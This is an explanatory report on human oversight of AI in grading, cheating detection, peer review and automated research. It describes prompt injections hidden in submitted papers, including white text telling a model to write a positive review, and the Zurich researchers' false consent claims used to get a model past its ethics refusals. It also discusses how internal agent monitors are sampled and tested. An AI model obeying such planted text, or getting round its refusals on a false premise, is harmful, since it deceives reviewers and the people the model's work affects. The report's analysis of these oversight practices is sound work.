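The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they decide on admission, evaluate what students have learned, determine what level of education someone should receive or detect cheating during tests. Its human oversight requirements will apply to these systems from December 2027 but, as with loans, will not require a person to read each script. The Act's preamble suggests that a tool could be exempt if it only looks for departures from a teacher's usual grading pattern, which would make it easier to use AI to check human markers than to replace them.

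California's AB 2370, passed in 2024, applies to community colleges, which are public colleges that mostly offer two-year courses. It requires the instructor of record for each course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications for teaching staff, so a college cannot put a chatbot in charge of a class. The law does not set a minimum for what that person must do, so one instructor could be responsible for a course in which software explains the material, answers questions and proposes every grade. Under federal funding rules, online students are supposed to have regular and substantive contact with an instructor, which may limit such arrangements more than AB 2370 does.

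### Charges that rest on a detector

Colleges also use software to decide whether a student has cheated. A detector estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text, largely from how predictable the words are. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them involving AI, according to internal documents described in Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). The university relied on a detector from Turnitin, which had warned customers not to penalise a student on the detector's result alone.

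Bergin (2025), reporting for Australia's public broadcaster, describes a nursing student, Madeleine, who was accused by email during her final placement, while she was applying for jobs. The investigation took six months, during which her transcript listed results as withheld. Dataconomy adds that the university expected accused students to prove their innocence and demanded extensive documents, such as their notes.

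The university's deputy vice-chancellor called the figures substantially overstated, without giving alternative figures, and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025. Nobody knows what share of the accused students were innocent, and the dismissal rate does not measure it. The university may find against a student who wrote her own essay if she has to prove that she wrote it and has thrown away her notes.

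How far graders can trust an AI detector depends on how common cheating is. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of AI-written essays and 1 per cent of honest ones, and students hand in 10,000 essays.

| Share written by AI | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| 2% | 160 | 98 | 38% |

In the second row, punishing everyone the detector flags would mean punishing 98 honest students. Suppose a teacher talks to each of the 258 flagged students about the essay, and 80 per cent of those who didn't write it cannot explain it, compared with 10 per cent of those who did. If the college punishes only students who fail this discussion, it punishes 128 cheats and about 10 honest students. Another 32 cheats go unpunished, which seems acceptable if it spares 88 honest students.

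The discussion helps this much only because it is independent of the detector. JCQ suggests that teachers who suspect misuse may find a second detector helpful, but two programs that both look for predictable wording will tend to flag the same honest essay. JCQ mentions that a student's command of English can affect the result. In a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven early detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of English essays by non-native speakers. Later detectors may well do better, but running a second one would still be a poor way to catch the first one's errors.

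Cases published by JCQ give examples of better evidence. In one, a history teacher noticed that parts of two pupils' coursework did not fit their usual writing. The school then ran a detector, and both pupils admitted using ChatGPT. In another, an examiner found frequent American spellings and unusually sophisticated ideas in a religious studies exam. A detector gave a high score, and the pupil denied everything. Later evidence showed that the school had left her computer connected to the internet and that her marks were out of line with her earlier work. This makes the finding much more reliable, but the exam board took away her marks for the paper before the school made that comparison.

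Regulators now broadly accept that a detector should not decide a case. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) tells exam boards to treat detectors as sources of evidence, not as "sole determinants". The University of Melbourne requires staff to consider additional evidence before they report a student, according to the student magazine Farrago. As in European data law, the word "sole" leaves a loophole, because a teacher could add a sentence about an essay's tone and pass the score on. A stronger rule would require evidence that the teacher obtained without the detector, and would make the college prove its case.

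Good evidence of AI cheating is becoming scarcer. LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face ‘life-altering’ penalties, Ofqual says* reports that Bauckham calls teachers' knowledge of their pupils the "most powerful weapon" against it, but expects detection to become harder. England had 100 proven cases of AI plagiarism at GCSE, AS and A-level in summer 2025, surely a small part of the total. In November 2026, Ofqual announced in its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* that it would propose changes to coursework in A-level history and English, because it is increasingly hard to establish who wrote an unsupervised essay. If a conscientious teacher can't find out what happened, she lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and giving her more authority won't help. Having pupils write under supervision, or discuss their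 work as part of the assessment, makes most accusations unnecessary.

### Feedback and the cost of human marking

Letting AI comment on a draft is consistent with these arguments. If it wrongly tells a pupil that her second paragraph is weak, she can ignore the comment or ask her teacher. If she acts on it, she may lose an evening's work. She may also get the comment in a minute, when a teacher with 150 pupils would need a week. The case for a qualified person is stronger for a final grade, a refused place or a finding of misconduct, because these are much harder to undo.

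A practice score that nobody checked because it didn't matter becomes consequential if the school keeps it and later uses it to move a pupil into a lower class. Relying on software can also weaken a teacher's judgment. She knows a pupil's style because she has read his work, and if software reads all the drafts, she may no longer notice when an essay isn't his. Williamson lists the loss of marking expertise among the risks of AI in exams, and the same could happen in classrooms.

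The serious objection to requiring human oversight of grading is that human marking is slow, expensive and inconsistent. The e-Assessment Association points out that examiners get tired and that their standards drift, which is why exam boards already use second markers and statistical checks. A good program does not get tired. Only about half of English candidates get the grade a senior examiner would give, so defenders of human marking can't claim that it protects pupils from arbitrary results.

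However, a single program's mistakes may be harder to average out. When several examiners mark a pupil's papers, harsh and generous marking partly cancel out. If one program marks everything and undervalues a certain way of arguing, every pupil who argues that way loses marks on every paper. A board that relied on a single program would therefore need to check for such patterns by group and by type of answer, as Williamson recommends.

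Ofqual is most encouraging about using AI to check examiners' marking. Suppose examiners make a serious error on 5 per cent of 100,000 scripts, and an AI marker disagrees with them on 80 per cent of those scripts and 10 per cent of the rest. Senior examiners would then re-read 13,500 scripts and could correct 4,000 of the 5,000 errors. This answers the complaint about inconsistent marking, but it costs more than ordinary marking.

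A state that cannot pay people to read every answer needs another way to grade them. For short answers, software that has passed a test like the one in Texas is a reasonable substitute, and the money saved might do more good in classrooms. Texas could still protect the pupils with most to lose by having a person read the machine-scored answers of anyone who narrowly fails a test required for graduation, at no charge and without waiting for the district to ask. If 4 per cent of pupils narrowly failed, the state would need to have 4 per cent of the scripts read again.

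## Peer review and research done by AI

A wrong scientific result can mislead everyone who builds on it, and a badly planned experiment can harm people who never agreed to take part. Universities, journals and funders therefore put people in charge of three decisions: what researchers may do to human subjects, which results other scientists should accept as true, and what to study next. AI now plays some part in all three. Some of these decisions also affect scientists' careers, since those who can't publish or win grants may lose their jobs.

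### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

For about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to test how well a language model could persuade people in real debates on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users award a "delta" to someone who has changed or seriously challenged their view. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

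The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The people they argued with had not agreed to take part. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* quotes instructions in which the researchers claimed that the users had given informed consent and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably added this because language models often refuse requests that look unethical.

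The researchers said they had manually checked every comment for harm. If they did so before posting, a person approved every comment, and the experiment met the strictest standard for overseeing individual outputs. But this check was unlikely to catch the problem, because a comment from an invented assault survivor can be polite, relevant and free of insults. It is objectionable because it is false and its reader never agreed to be an experimental subject. The lack of consent was part of the plan and affected all 1,783 comments, so a checker who accepted the plan would have had no reason to stop any of them on that ground. Michigan's fraud investigators had the same problem when they applied the state's rule on averaging wages.

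A university ethics committee reviewed the study's design before the first comment was posted. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee made recommendations the researchers did not follow. A university spokesperson, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, said that such assessments "are recommendations that are not legally binding". The committee provided institutional oversight, but it lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. The university has since given the principal investigator a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The committee plans stricter reviews and wants to coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

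The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. This argument has some merit, because people who know they are arguing with software may react differently, and the public has good reason to want to know whether covert persuasion works. The university also judged the risks to be minimal. But there were other ways to study the question. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) cites the moderators' example of OpenAI, which tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. Researchers could also recruit volunteers who accept in advance that some of the people they debate may not be real. Someone who doesn't stand to publish the results should decide whether extra realism justifies deceiving strangers, and a binding committee decision would have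 ensured this.

In 2025 a group of bioethicists including Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp proposed specialised language models for ethics committees. The models would screen applications, check them for consistency with earlier decisions and prepare a preliminary analysis, while the committee would still make the important judgments. Such a model might notice a missing consent form within seconds, whereas applicants often wait weeks for a committee to notice one. It would not have prevented the Zurich experiment, because the committee had already given its advice, which was not binding. It would also depend on what applicants write, and the Zurich researchers had already told one model that their subjects had consented.

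As with criminal sentences, a committee would have no agreed right answers to test such a model against. A cautious arrangement would let software return an incomplete application or send it to the full committee, but leave every approval to people. California's rule for health insurers uses the same logic with the roles reversed, so software may approve but only a doctor may deny.

### Rules for reviewers who use AI

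In peer review, specialists read a paper or grant application and advise a journal, conference or funder whether to accept it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, banned its reviewers from using generative AI in June 2023. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) presents the ban as a clarification of the agency's confidentiality rules. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished proposal into a chatbot may be giving it to an outside company. The US National Science Foundation's *Notice to Research Community* is narrower. It forbids reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools that the agency has not approved.

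Confidentiality is a good reason to forbid some AI tools, but since some models run on a reviewer's own computer, it is a weak reason to forbid them all. The geneticist Jake Michaelson calls the NIH ban a "technophobic retreat" and would rather have ChatGPT review his proposals than "a lazy human reviewer". He is quoted in an article from the journal Science, which STM Publishing reposted under the title *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*.

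Reviewers' time is scarce. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for January 2027. Most panels will discuss only 30 to 35 per cent of them, instead of the usual half, so between 5,000 and 7,000 applications that would normally be discussed will not be. Three reviewers will still critique each application, and those in the middle third can still win funding. The agency attributes the change to record numbers of applications, after a lapse in government funding in 2025 created a backlog. The AI ban rules out one way of easing the shortage, though it did not cause it.

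Machine-learning conferences have tried to distinguish between kinds of AI help. For its 2026 conference, ICML assigned each reviewer to one of two policies, based partly on what authors and reviewers wanted. Policy A prohibited any use of language models. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish the wording of a review, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or suggest questions for the authors. In the conference's sample workflow for Policy B, the reviewer writes down her judgment and her three main reasons for it before she opens the model again to polish the text. Answering first made people less likely to adopt a machine's wrong answer in the experiments on food choices and X-rays.

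ICML also checked for reviewers who broke the stricter policy. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers added an instruction, invisible to human readers, to the PDF of every submission. It told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. They found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. A person then checked each flagged review.

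This test looks for something the organisers planted, unlike the detectors that universities have used to accuse students. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. But reviewers can escape the test by rewriting the text or finding the hidden instruction. It therefore misses many violations, and the true number is probably higher than the number caught. AI Productivity mentions a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI in peer review, though many may have been allowed to.

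The conference rejected 497 papers by 398 of these reviewers, who had been designated to review in return for submitting. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews, and the rejected papers may have been good. Any co-authors who had kept the rules had their papers rejected too. The penalty is harsh, but the reviewers broke a promise and the evidence against them is strong. *AI's latest casualty* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgment to the person who made it, which is a reason to take such promises seriously.

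The 2026 rules of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, rely on disclosure. Reviewers may use a language model if they say so, protect the paper's confidentiality and accept the consequences of any falsehood it produces. The conference also requires a human author "for accountability", even when a model did all the research. Holding reviewers responsible for a model's falsehoods could make them the kind of scapegoat Elish describes. The risk is smaller than for a safety driver, though, because reviewers choose to use the model and can protect themselves by reading the paper.

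Some authors also hid instructions in their ICLR submissions, such as a line of white text telling a model to write a positive review. The conference treats this as attempted collusion. The trick works only if the reviewer lets a model decide, so reviewers who form their own opinions are a practical defence.

### How good AI reviews are

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence went further than either conference by commissioning AI reviews itself. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, the association's 2026 conference, gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The system examined each paper in five stages, from its argument to its significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised its own draft. Generating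 all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for finding technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues and making technical errors of their own. About 47 per cent of committee members agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and about 49 per cent that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

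These ratings are opinions from volunteers who knew which reviews were written by AI. Authors supplied about two-thirds of the ratings of human reviews but fewer than a third of the ratings of AI reviews, and an author whose paper a human has just criticised isn't a neutral judge. The preference for AI was weaker among committee members. Better evidence comes from a test in which Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers. Their system found substantially more of the errors than a language model that was simply asked to review the paper.

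Only 14 per cent of committee members thought the AI review had changed their evaluation. This could mean that they kept their independence, or that they ignored useful warnings. The figure may also be an underestimate, since in the hiring experiments AI advice influenced some people who thought it was unimportant.

Human reviewers set a low standard of comparison for AI reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent with each other. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they share half of their choices, 12.5 per cent of papers are accepted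 only by the first committee and another 12.5 per cent only by the second, so the committees disagree on 25 per cent. If each accepted a quarter at random, they would disagree on 37.5 per cent.

A rejected author could therefore reasonably ask for a better procedure, whether people or AI carry it out. The AAAI arrangement is promising for the same reason as AI checks on examiners' marking. It adds a reader whose mistakes seem to differ from those of human reviewers, and leaves the decision to people who can weigh both kinds of review. It doesn't show that AI reviews could replace human ones, because nobody tried that.

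### When AI produces the research

Reviewers also have to assess results that AI systems produced. In November 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in the journal Nature that its automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Software planned the experiments, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software interpreted the X-ray measurements meant to show what each sample contained.

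Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. They argued that the software often analyzed the X-ray patterns poorly. They also thought many of the supposed discoveries were known compounds in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had assumed an ordered arrangement. A reviewer without experience of such patterns could easily miss that a computed fit is bad or that a disordered structure would explain the data equally well.

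The paper had passed Nature's human peer reviewers, so a requirement for *some* human review would have made no difference. The specialists who caught the problem had the right training, access to the data and enough interest to spend time on it. The A-Lab applied the same analysis to every sample, so one expert who studied a few patterns closely before publication might have found a fault that affected most of the list.

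Kirgis and colleagues tested how well AI can conduct a whole study. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out many steps by itself. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for computing and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the results as they would a conference submission.

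They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had been asked to find a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

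The agents' failures came from poor judgment about when the evidence was good enough and when to start again, not from a lack of technical skill. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not expected. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant attempt to hide bad results, and both agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them.

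The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It found many of the faults that the human experts later named, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. People at AAAI-26 also complained that AI reviews mixed major and minor faults. The agents mostly responded to the criticism by adding caveats. They also put too much weight on the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting some early drafts.

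Both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have done as well as the strict AI reviewer. Such a program's catch rate and wrongful override rate would both be 100 per cent. The result therefore doesn't show that the strict reviewer can recognise bad research. A fair test needs some good papers too, preferably ones the model cannot already have read.

The experiment also covered only two questions, and the judges knew that AI had written the papers. They had also already chosen their own methods. A repeat on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so a fault in one model is a less likely explanation. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. The finding may not hold for newer models, but checking papers this way will still require experts who have already worked on the question for months, and very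 few such experts exist for any given paper. If agents start to produce thousands of papers, less qualified reviewers will have to judge most of them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics may offer a way around this shortage. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. In August the company published solutions to ten open problems. Quartz (2026) reports that they came with a 249-page manuscript and formal versions in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician writing in Lean spells out every definition and step, and a program checks that each step follows. She marks any gap with the word "sorry", and OpenAI's proofs contained none.

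A proof-checking program is better than a human referee at finding errors of logic. Its accuracy doesn't depend on the proof's length or author. Unless the program itself has a fault, it catches every invalid step and never rejects a valid one, so it doesn't add mistakes as a reviewer can.

However, the program checks only the statement it receives. Suppose someone wants to prove that every network of a certain type has a useful property, but mistakenly defines the type as having more than five points and fewer than four. No such network exists, so the claim is trivially true, and the program will accept a proof of it. An expert has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* makes a similar point and adds that experts must judge whether a result is new and relevant.

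This still saves experts a great deal of time. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, many of them with formal proofs. If a specialist needs a week to check an ordinary manuscript but only a day to check a formal statement and its definitions, one person would need about 15 working years to referee all 722 in the ordinary way, but only about three if every manuscript had a formal proof. The manuscripts without formal proofs still need the full week each, and readers should treat their results as unverified claims until someone has checked them.

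A formal proof also doesn't show how many other attempts failed. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten August results, but the programmer Simon Willison noted on the day of the announcement that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success (Willison 2026). The number of failures doesn't affect whether a proof is right, but it matters to a funder who wants to know how often the method works.

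The formal proofs also separate producing an argument from taking responsibility for it, which scientific authorship usually combines. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the system generated the arguments and that claiming human authorship would be a misrepresentation, but the company accepts responsibility for their correctness. ICLR instead secures accountability by requiring a human author. OpenAI's approach describes more honestly who did what, provided that a company that accepts responsibility also corrects its mistakes.

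Most of science has no similar check. Lean could verify the A-Lab's arithmetic, but not whether a powder in a furnace had the structure the software assigned to it. It also could not have shown the agent in the NeurIPS experiment that a handful of failed signals was too few. Both questions depend on measurements and on a judgment about how much evidence is enough.

### Choosing what to study next

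AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones, so their agents influence the direction of research. Anthropic claims that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company derived this figure from its internal records, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic adds that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area it measured. Anthropic's figures, like OpenAI's below, are self-reported.

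OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. The company says "people still set our research priorities", choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

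If these statements are accurate, people keep the decisions that matter most, but smaller decisions can still determine those. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests. A research director who set the question and read only the final report might conclude that those ideas had failed and fund something else. The decision would formally be hers, but the agent would have determined it, much as SCHUFA's score determined the bank's decision.

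*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and free researchers to spend more time checking. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work than people can read, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes. The Polish doctors who worked with AI faced the same danger. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

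### Reviewing a billion decisions

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. Having a person review each decision for ten seconds would take more than 17,000 reviewers working 160 hours a month. Even at the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged, it would take about 2,100.

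Anthropic uses software instead. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, an automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, which comes to more than 21,000 in the month. A second program reads the agents' records afterwards and, according to Mint, flags about 100,000 a week for further automated checks. People see about 50 of these.

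The human role is therefore very small, and the published figures don't show how well the monitors work. A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. To find out, the company would have to plant harmful actions among the ordinary ones and measure how many the monitor catches and how often it wrongly overrides an action. Chan and colleagues propose that companies measure retrospectively how often errors escaped review, but they rate this among the most laborious of their measurements.

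When reviewers are scarce, they can read a random sample of an agent's decisions, as Utah plans for prescription renewals. This works well for common faults. If 1 per cent of the decisions are bad, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. For the same chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 47,000 decisions, the sample would have to contain about 141,000. Reviewers would also find the bad decision only after the agent had acted on it.

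The alternative is to require human approval only for high-stakes decisions. A study by Anthropic, summarised in the newsletter Latent Space, estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions its models take through software tools appear irreversible. The study covered general use of the models rather than Anthropic's own research, but the figure gives a rough idea of the workload. The table also includes a narrower category, which might cover starting a large training run, giving an agent new permissions or releasing a model. The size of this category and all the review times are guesses.

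| What people review | Decisions per month | Time for each | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 1 billion | 10 seconds | about 17,400 |
| Every irreversible decision (0.8%) | 8 million | 1 minute | about 830 |
| A random sample likely to include one fault as rare as 1 in 47,000 | 141,000 | 1 minute | about 15 |
| Major decisions only (1 in 100,000) | 10,000 | 15 minutes | about 16 |

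Requiring human approval only for high-stakes actions comes closer to barring unsupervised decisions, since a qualified person controls each decision that could do serious harm. Reviewers also have time to think because they see few cases. The weak point is deciding which actions are major, which software will mostly have to do at such a scale. It may misclassify an action, and a series of minor steps may together have a major effect. Agents are also working longer without a person stepping in. Anthropic found that the very longest uninterrupted stretches of work by its coding tool nearly doubled in about three months, to more than 45 minutes in January 2026.

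A company could therefore combine the two methods, with people approving the major decisions and also reading a random sample of those the software had classed as minor. The sample would show how often the software wrongly classes a decision as minor. On the assumptions in the table, this would take about 30 reviewers, which a company of Anthropic's size could afford. But they would have to be experienced researchers, and reviewing would take time away from their own work.

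Who should choose the direction of research is a separate question. Anthropic's reviewers could check every major decision competently and still serve priorities that the public would reject. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety work. The figure understates the total, because the company classed work as capability research if it served safety and capability equally. An outsider may think 6 per cent is too low, but has no say in it. Under Green's framework, an agency would have to publish its justification and obtain approval. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to report their progress in automating AI research, which would make that progress public but would not require the companies to obtain approval.

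Restricting the riskiest work can also shift activity to other models. In August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59 per cent, but an increase in those assigned to other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. The other work may have been harmless. But if a company requires human approval only for its strongest model, its researchers have an incentive to use a slightly weaker one, so reviewers should also sample some of that work.
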